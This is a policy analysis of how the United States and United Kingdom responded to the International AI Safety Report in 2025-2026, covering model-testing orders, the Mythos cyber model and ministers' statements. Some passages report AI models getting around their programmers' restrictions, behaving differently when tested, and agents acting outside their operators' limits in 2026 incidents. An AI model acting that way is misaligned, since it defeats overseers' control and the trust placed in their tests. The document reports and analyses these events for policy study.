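The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio confirmed that the United States had not backed it. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. It remained unclear whether the United States objected to the text or to international agreements in general.

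In practice, the United States' refusal to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report meant that its name was missing from the report's list of countries. The report is not a treaty that countries sign. The 2026 edition lists every other country named in the 2025 edition, including China.

The later list begins with "including from", so it may be incomplete, and a gap on the panel does not necessarily mean that a government has withdrawn. The July 2025 list of Bengio's panel has "Awaiting nomination" beside Australia, which was back on the panel in time for the 2026 edition. The American absence was different because, according to Bengio, US officials took part and then decided not to be named.

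The United States withheld very little of substance by refusing to back the 2026 edition. Being listed as a backer would not have committed it to the findings, and the writers had already received the American comments. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon helped to write the edition. American companies were, if anything, more involved than the year before. Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and OpenAI, which is not on the 2025 list of reviewers, is on the 2026 one.

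The US refusal mainly weakened the report's authority. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, no longer had a member to do so. The refusal also gave other governments an example to follow, although none followed it for that edition.

### Objection to the content

American officials may simply have disliked the report's content. The 2026 edition still has sections on loss of control, manipulation and job losses, and it judges existing safeguards insufficient. An administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" could well have found that uncomfortable. It may also have disliked the word "safety" in the title, having just removed it from CAISI's name.

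The 2026 edition should have been easier for the administration to accept than its predecessor, which counts against this explanation. It had a narrower scope and left out bias and environmental damage, which are close to two of the subjects the White House wanted removed from NIST's framework. Bengio and colleagues made the change after what they called extensive consultation, and there is no sign that Washington asked for it. Much of what remained, on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the limits of testing, was close to CAISI's own work.

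A government that objected to a particular passage could also have used the UK government's procedure for recording dissent in the report. An American footnote on loss of control, for example, would have recorded the disagreement and kept the United States on the list. This procedure is less useful to a government that objects to the whole exercise, so the refusal looks more like a decision not to take part than a disagreement over findings.

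### Retreat from international bodies

The refusal is consistent with a wider US withdrawal from international bodies. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both exits took effect in January 2026. On 7 January 2026, he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organisations, conventions and treaties, including the IPCC, the climate panel on which the UK had modelled the AI report. Less than four weeks later, the 2026 edition appeared without US backing. Later in February, the United States voted against appointing the proposed members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which had not yet published any findings.

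The IPCC is the closest parallel, because it too assesses research and leaves policy to governments. But this administration rejects much of what the IPCC has found, so its exit from that body could reflect objections to the findings as well as a general retreat from international bodies. The vote on the UN panel is better evidence of a general retreat, because the panel had no findings to object to at the time.

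The timing would also explain why officials commented on drafts of the AI report and then refused to be named. They may have worked on it in good faith during 2025, until a decision by their superiors in January made further backing impossible. But they may also have refused because they asked for changes and did not get them. Their comments are not public, so this explanation cannot be checked.

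The Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not require the United States to refuse to back the 2026 edition. It said that too many efforts by bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition. It called for American diplomats to argue inside these bodies for innovation and against authoritarian influence. Staying on Bengio's panel would have suited that strategy. By January 2026, however, the administration was leaving many international bodies instead of arguing inside them.

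General retreat is therefore the likelier explanation, though it is an inference from the administration's other decisions and no document confirms it.

### The administration's own reasons

Two weeks after the 2026 edition came out, Kratsios led the American delegation to the summit in New Delhi and called on governments to reject global governance of AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". He wanted countries to decide their own course using the best available technology, which in his view was American. He also warned that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI at a critical moment, and urged them to use it in health care, education and farming.

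This argument is partly salesmanship, but it also has merit. Going without useful AI harms a country with too few doctors, and an international body that slowed adoption everywhere would impose that harm on people who had little say in the decision. The concern about China is also reasonable, because a government that expects its rivals to ignore agreed limits has reason to be careful about which limits it accepts.

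These are all arguments against international rules, but the report contains no such rules. It summarizes research and isn't allowed to include recommendations, so Kratsios's objection to global governance, taken literally, doesn't apply to it.

The administration could make a stronger version of the argument. The press treats a place on the list as "backing", so a government that opposes AI regulation may prefer not to lend its name to people who campaign for it, however many disclaimers come with the list. If this was the thinking, officials understood very well how people use the report as a symbol. But by leaving the panel, the United States also lost the ability to correct the draft from inside.

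The administration has not ruled out working with other countries on AI risks. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported. He added that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The 2026 edition covers both cyberattacks and deepfakes. In the week of Helberg's remarks, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models before release.

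## The United States after April 2026: model testing returns

The Trump administration declined to back the 2026 edition in February, when its officials still treated safety rules mainly as a burden on American companies. Anthropic then announced a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers. In June, the president signed an order inviting American companies to show the government their most capable models before release.

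### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* quotes the company's claim that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who could use the model to repair their own systems first. They reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI soon showed GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to its own small group of companies and agencies.

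Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, were the first senior officials to respond publicly. They called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. Federal agencies rushed to get access to Mythos, but the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* that White House officials were looking for ways around the resulting ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

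On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on testing. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", referring to the US medicines regulator. "Mythos is the first," he added (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

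Mythos was the main cause of this change, but officials had begun to reconsider earlier. One of Axios' sources said that before Mythos came out, the White House was already working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local government. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists two other causes: the dispute with Anthropic, and evidence that advanced models had got around restrictions set by their programmers. He also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, as saying in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction".

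### The testing agreements of May

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

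By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Testing had therefore continued under Trump despite Vance's speech in Paris. In May, the White House wanted more of it, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a "sharp change" from its previous approach.

The centre was poorly equipped for a larger role. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In April, the administration had dismissed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, within days of his appointment. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them he was getting the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

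### How the June order works

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but withdrew it at the last minute. He said he was worried about stifling innovation. Several executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected to the order. The draft gave the government access to new models for 90 days, while the version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine considers this the only substantive difference.

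The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, sets out the review in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
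3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

According to press accounts, including one by the trade publication PPC Land, the review takes place up to 30 days before public release. Under the order, that period falls before release to trusted partners, which would normally come before public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than those accounts suggest.

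The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share the work of setting up the tests and the review. They must consult several others, including the White House chief of staff and the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had been doing this kind of testing for two years and the 2025 Action Plan had put it in charge of testing for national security risks.

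This division of labour worried observers. CSIS pointed out that the order gives consulting roles to several of the offices with the most technical expertise, while the president's chief of staff takes part in the review. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land summarises, explained the Treasury's large role by saying it may be one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff survived the cuts.

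The order's other provisions concern defence against hackers. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to protect themselves, and prosecutors must give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

### What the order excludes

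The order's review section may not be used to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can decline to take part without penalty. If it takes part and the NSA finds its model alarming, the order gives the government no power to delay the release.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. CAISI still tests models for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the June order does not address those risks or loss of control.

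A voluntary scheme may also miss the models that most need testing. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, expects companies that already test thoroughly to take part and gain the government's endorsement. He expects less careful companies to stay away and Chinese developers to ignore the scheme. Ferren thinks the leading American companies will cooperate, if only to head off stricter rules. But researchers have shown that open-weight models can reproduce some of the reasoning Mythos uses to find flaws.

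Vinh Nguyen, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a problem with the threshold. A model that seems unremarkable when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software and lets it act by itself. Models may also behave differently in tests, as Bengio and colleagues had warned. The order leaves both problems to the agencies that design the tests.

### Reversal or continuity

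CSIS argued that the order changed little. The five leading American developers already had agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS said the administration had "a brief flirtation" with licensing before returning to its usual view that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

Others saw a reversal. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the new policy "a 180" for an administration that had opposed any regulation. PPC Land wrote that the White House had come "full circle" in 17 months by creating a voluntary version of the reporting the administration had abolished on its first day. Davis Wright Tremaine described a "marked change" and suggested that officials might use the review period to extract concessions from companies that had supposedly volunteered.

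Chowdhury and CSIS disagreed partly because they were commenting at different times. Chowdhury spoke on 6 May, when Hassett was comparing AI models to medicines and compulsory approval seemed possible. CSIS later assessed what remained after the technology industry and other parts of the White House had objected. By then, CSIS had the better case on regulation, because the administration still refused to require AI companies to do anything before releasing a model.

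The case for a reversal is stronger on whether the government should examine new models at all. In Paris, Vance presented safety as a distraction from building AI, but in June the administration asked intelligence officials to decide which models were dangerous enough for early inspection. Four days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Klare reported that it requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for the AI that defence and intelligence agencies use. The memorandum binds the government's own agencies, which the administration has always been more willing to do.

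### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal did not name its sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The story gained support in November, when ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

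The review framework is also secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the document, but did not release it or disclose the testing metrics or starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that allied governments would have to guess at them.

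This secrecy is a problem for the International AI Safety Report, which depends on published research. Few people outside the developers can test an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards removed. If CAISI keeps its results private, Bengio's team has to rely more on what companies choose to disclose. The United States also left the panel, so it has no nominee who could tell the team, even in general terms, where the public evidence is out of date.

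Some of the secrecy is defensible. A detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals until companies had patched the flaws. But this risk doesn't justify withholding everything. CAISI could, for instance, publish how often a model's safeguards failed without explaining how to defeat them.

The centre has continued to publish some work on methods. In October, the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with it, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. On 24 November, it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much more people can do with AI than without it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump ordered agencies in September to use in place of "AI".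 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

The United States has also stayed in some international work on testing. In July, it was still listed as a member in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of a meeting in Seoul where government testing bodies compared their methods. Shared methods would make it easier for Bengio's team to compare test results from different countries, but only if governments publish the results.

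### The reasons officials gave

None of the main documents behind the return to testing mentions the International AI Safety Report.

| Document or statement | Reason given for testing | Sources and policies mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's announcement, 5 May | Understanding frontier AI and "its national security implications" | The commerce secretary's directives; the Action Plan |
| Hassett's interview, 6 May | Models that could create vulnerabilities | Mythos |
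| Executive order, 2 June | "New national security considerations" | Federal statutes |
| White House fact sheet, 2 June | New cyber and national security considerations | Trump's earlier orders, plans and strategies |

In the February 2026 edition, two months before Mythos, Bengio and colleagues had been much more specific. They cited an AI agent's success in a competition to find software flaws, and the use of AI by criminals and state-linked groups. This evidence offered officials a reason to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order's only explanation is a sentence saying that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but raises new security considerations. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds only that officials want to protect American inventions and critical systems from adversaries.

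The order doesn't mention the report, but this proves little, because it doesn't mention Mythos either, and nearly everyone who has written about the order traces it to that model. The timing and officials' statements are better evidence of what prompted the order. Hassett named Mythos, Bessent met the banks because of it, and the order followed within two months. No comparable statement or meeting connects the order to the report. Officials may have learned something from the drafts they commented on in 2025, but by July of that year the Action Plan had already committed them to testing for cyber risks.

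Mythos probably influenced officials more than the report did because it made the danger immediate. The competition result measured what AI could do in a test, while Mythos was a finished product that could attack software the government was running, and its maker considered it too dangerous for general release.

The administration had responded to what the report calls the evidence dilemma by waiting for more evidence, and it came in a fairly harmless form. Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do, announced it and restricted access. This was partly luck. As Klare noted, experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would soon have them, and another developer might have released such a model without warning.

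### A senator's case for publishing

The clearest objection to CAISI's silence came from Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican senator and so a member of the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

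Budd's footnotes cite the Wall Street Journal, the executive order and two CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek's models. He did not cite the International AI Safety Report, although its findings on the limits of testing would have supported him. He argued for public evidence on the grounds of American leadership and competition with China, and did not mention the needs of an international assessment. His letter shows that a Republican could argue for open safety research in 2026 without relying on international science, though one letter can't show how Congress as a whole has used the report.

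By August, other members of Congress were also asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its findings, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### From the summer's incidents to December

Over the summer, concern spread from people misusing AI to AI agents misbehaving on their own. By September, companies were reporting more and more cases of agents "going rogue". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on leading developers to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

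On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". The text also leaves room for regulation, since it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

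The accord is the closest the administration has come to acting on loss of control, which was missing from the Action Plan and the June order. ABC News linked the accord to "alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control". It followed the incidents within weeks, but the 2026 edition's warning about loss of control had not prompted a White House accord in February.

Another explanation is political. Rugaber and colleagues described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and voters of both parties were opposing new data centres. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and CSIS had cited polls in which most people wanted the federal government to regulate AI even if that slowed innovation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects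 AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Trump's statements have remained mixed. On the day of the accord, he promised to "never stifle" the growth of AI. In early October, he named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December, while explaining why he preferred "super" to "artificial", he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

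The president has also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members he appoints. His administration had refused to endorse the international assessment.

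## The United Kingdom: the government that commissioned the report

British officials helped produce the 2026 edition, while the United States kept its name off it. The UK commissioned the report, owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat, so no government has had easier access to the findings or more reason to act on them. British ministers praised each edition when it came out, but mostly relied on other evidence when they explained their policy on frontier AI.

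### What Britain provides

The secretariat organises reviews of the drafts and handles enquiries. The 2025 edition lists eight secretariat staff at AISI and two at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio then directed. The following year's edition lists nine at AISI and five at Mila. Both editions are marked "Crown owned", meaning that the British state holds the copyright, and an open licence lets anyone reuse the text. The UK's panel member in 2025 was Chris Johnson, who advised ministers as chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

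In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio thanked the UK government and wrote that it had agreed the scientists "should have complete independence". The rules give him the final say on the wording, and there is no sign that ministers tried to change it. Bengio has another connection to the AI Security Institute, which names him as a member of its advisory board. Even if a minister overlooked the findings, others in government knew about them.

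The government meant this arrangement to last only until countries agreed on a permanent international home for the report. In January 2025, it expected the decision to draw on talks in several forums, including the network of national AI safety institutes and the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. A year later the secretariat was still at AISI, according to PR Newswire. By then the UN, one possible host, had its own scientific panel. Some of the work seemed to be moving to Montreal, judging by Mila's larger team, but the copyright and the address for enquiries were still British.

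Relying on one government is risky. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that had published the report and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move brought the institute closer to the centre of government, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends Cabinet. But a prime minister with less interest in AI could have used the same reorganisation to close the secretariat.

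### A growth plan and a covering letter

In January 2025, the Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to make Britain one of the world's largest centres of AI innovation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote when introducing it that Britain should lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". The plan could not have cited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which came out later, but the interim report had been public since May 2024.

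Kyle connected the two documents himself in a letter on 29 January, sending the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) began with the growth plan, writing that the steps the government was taking on safety meant Britain was "now in a position to harness AI's incredible potential". He then introduced the report, predicted that it would become an important resource for policymakers worldwide, and promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He did not say which findings mattered most for Britain or what the government would do about them.

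The order of the letter makes the work on safety sound nearly finished, but he had little reason to think so, given the bleak findings on existing safeguards in the report he enclosed.

### Paris, Munich and a new name

Two weeks later, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It did not cite the statement's failure to mention the report, though that would have been an obvious complaint for the report's sponsor to make. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, writing for RUSI, thought the refusal could show a willingness to "defend the Bletchley legacy". Refusing also put Britain on the same side as the United States, which had refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain's stated reasons don't show whether defending that legacy or siding with the United States mattered more.

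Three days after the summit, on 14 February, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In a written statement published by UK Parliament, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

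Kyle wrote to Onwurah again on 24 February, listing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would study (UK government, 2025). Other bodies would deal with bias and freedom of speech. He said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, a reason that does not draw on the report.

It is odd for a laboratory that tests AI models to say that it does not deal with freedom of speech. The most likely explanation is that Kyle was also speaking to Washington. In Paris three days earlier, Vance had complained of ideological bias and censorship, and Kyle's list of things the institute did not do addressed both complaints. Kyle never said this was his reason, so this is an inference from the timing and his wording.

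People close to the institute disagreed about how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, its chairman, told The Independent that its focus "from the start has been on security". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. The original mandate supports Birtwistle. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the government's promise, when it launched the institute in 2023, to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Hogarth may still have been right about how his staff spent their time.

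The institute kept working on loss of control after its change of name. In May 2025, the trade association techUK (2025) described the institute's continuing work on risks from models' autonomous behaviour, manipulation of people's opinions and disruption to society. Kyle had therefore dropped biased output, which the 2025 edition listed among the well-established harms, and kept loss of control, the most disputed harm.

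A year later, the 2026 edition left out bias as well. The omission resembles Kyle's decision, but there is little evidence of British influence. Bengio sets the report's scope, and he said he narrowed it to complement the UN panel. He also kept chapters on job losses and people's growing reliance on AI, neither of which was on Kyle's list.

### The bill that did not come

Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. On 17 January 2025, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed with the Commons science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said they would consult on proposals "shortly".

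According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the press expected the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. These plans existed before the 2025 edition came out, so the report can't have produced them, and it didn't help to carry them through. In October 2026, Rough (2026) wrote in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government had not introduced legislation on the subject. Ministers had obtained new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

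Narayan gave two reasons for relying on existing law. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, an MP or peer asked about the merits of requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" because AI has so many applications. He had earlier told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the way AI was likely to develop.

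The first reason works well for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, where a health regulator can judge the tool in its setting, but badly for a model that can do harm in its developer's test environment before anyone has put it to use. The second reason is close to one half of the report's evidence dilemma, the danger that an early law will entrench measures that don't work. That danger is a fair argument for making a law flexible, but a weaker argument for having no law.

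In a June 2026 House of Lords debate called by Lord Holmes, one speaker demanded an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, began with AI's potential for science, public services and economic growth. The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

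### How ministers used the report

Ministers spoke about the report mainly when they were publishing it.

| Occasion | What the minister said about the report | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle's press statement, January 2025 | It would help decision-makers "seize the opportunities of AI" | Symbolic |
| Kyle's letter to Onwurah, January 2025 | It was "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety" | Symbolic |
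| Foreword by Kyle and France's Clara Chappaz, January 2025 | Experts still disagree about where AI is heading; people will not adopt AI without safety | Mostly symbolic, partly conceptual |
| Narayan's foreword, February 2026 | It was "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" | Symbolic |
| Narayan's press statement, February 2026 | It gave governments evidence "to take the right decisions today" | Symbolic |

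In each case, the minister was supporting the government's existing policy of getting people and businesses to adopt AI. The argument is that people won't use AI they don't trust and that safety research builds trust. This is reasonable, but it would hold whatever the report had found. The joint foreword comes nearest to conceptual use, because Kyle and Chappaz told readers that the field was unsettled. Narayan's foreword mentions no specific finding, while the Indian minister's, printed after it, at least mentions tests of models and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

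In Parliament, ministers pointed to AISI's work. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a January 2026 question about ethical safeguards by listing existing laws on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and then citing the institute's work. In the April answer he said AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and inform government decisions, much the same purposes that governments had given Bengio at Bletchley. During a debate in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he spoke of ensuring that companies "are able to make their own products safe", and gave the example of a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse.

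### After the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted outside the limits their operators had set. On 4 September, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether developers had to report such incidents and whether he still thought voluntary commitments were enough, but she did not cite the report either.

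Three days later, Narayan (2026) made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314). He said that all the incidents had happened in testing or development environments, some of them misconfigured, and that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. He also warned that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its capabilities advanced faster than the methods for controlling it.

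That warning could have come from either edition of the report, but the statement does not mention the report at all, which is the clearest omission in the British case. Narayan had signed the foreword seven months earlier. He traced AISI's history back to Bletchley and described its work at length, but did not say that it houses the report's secretariat. On international cooperation, he named AISI's counterparts abroad and the foreign partners of the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that advises on computer security.

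His evidence came from AISI. In May, the institute had published test results showing that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. The closest figure in the 2026 edition is for programming, where agents could complete some tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. AISI's result was newer and dealt directly with the danger under discussion, so Narayan had a good reason to prefer it. A government with its own laboratory needs an international summary less than most, which may explain why the UK so rarely cites the report it commissioned.

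Most of the measures in the statement were for defence and recovery:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that responds to incidents involving AI agents.
- £210 million for the cyber security of public services, and £90 million over three years for the wider economy.
- The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats, including those that use AI.
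- Guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre on running AI agents securely, and tighter controls on AISI's own tests.

Narayan conceded that the organisations the agents had affected all met their countries' cyber security standards. If so, better defences among potential victims can solve only part of the problem, and the missing controls were at the organisations running the agents. He offered those organisations advice and said he would consider strengthening the protections in codes and guidance, but he proposed no new law for frontier model developers.

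Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, also asked about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 13 October, the committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, company representatives, AISI and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

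Narayan (2026) had spoken at Imperial College London the day before that hearing. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until the state created an inspectorate to enforce them in 1833. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison is a good argument for funding AISI, but unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no laws to enforce and tests models with the companies' consent.

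He went further than before on legislation, promising that the government "will legislate wherever necessary", but gave no date for a frontier AI bill. He also said that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. To explain why the government took the danger seriously, he pointed to "extraordinary predictions" in recent weeks by AI companies and their employees. Such predictions attract more attention than an assessment by a hundred experts, but they are less reliable because the people making them often have a commercial or personal stake. Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, highlighted his warning about cyberattacks. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, quoted his description of frontier AI as a matter of national security and "democratic power",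 and asked whether his pledges went far enough.

The Commons Library published Rough's briefing on the same day as the speech. The briefing is meant to give MPs of all parties a neutral introduction, so the report would have been a natural source, but Rough's summary of the briefing does not name it. She tells MPs that researchers disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, and links to a paper by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. She lists global summits and new testing institutions as the government's alternatives to legislation, but not the report, which came out of the first summit.

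### What the committees recommended

By then, two parliamentary committees had lost patience with voluntary measures. In September, the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Their main complaint was that developers can pass legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, and that these users are often less able to spot the risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The government had until mid-November to reply.

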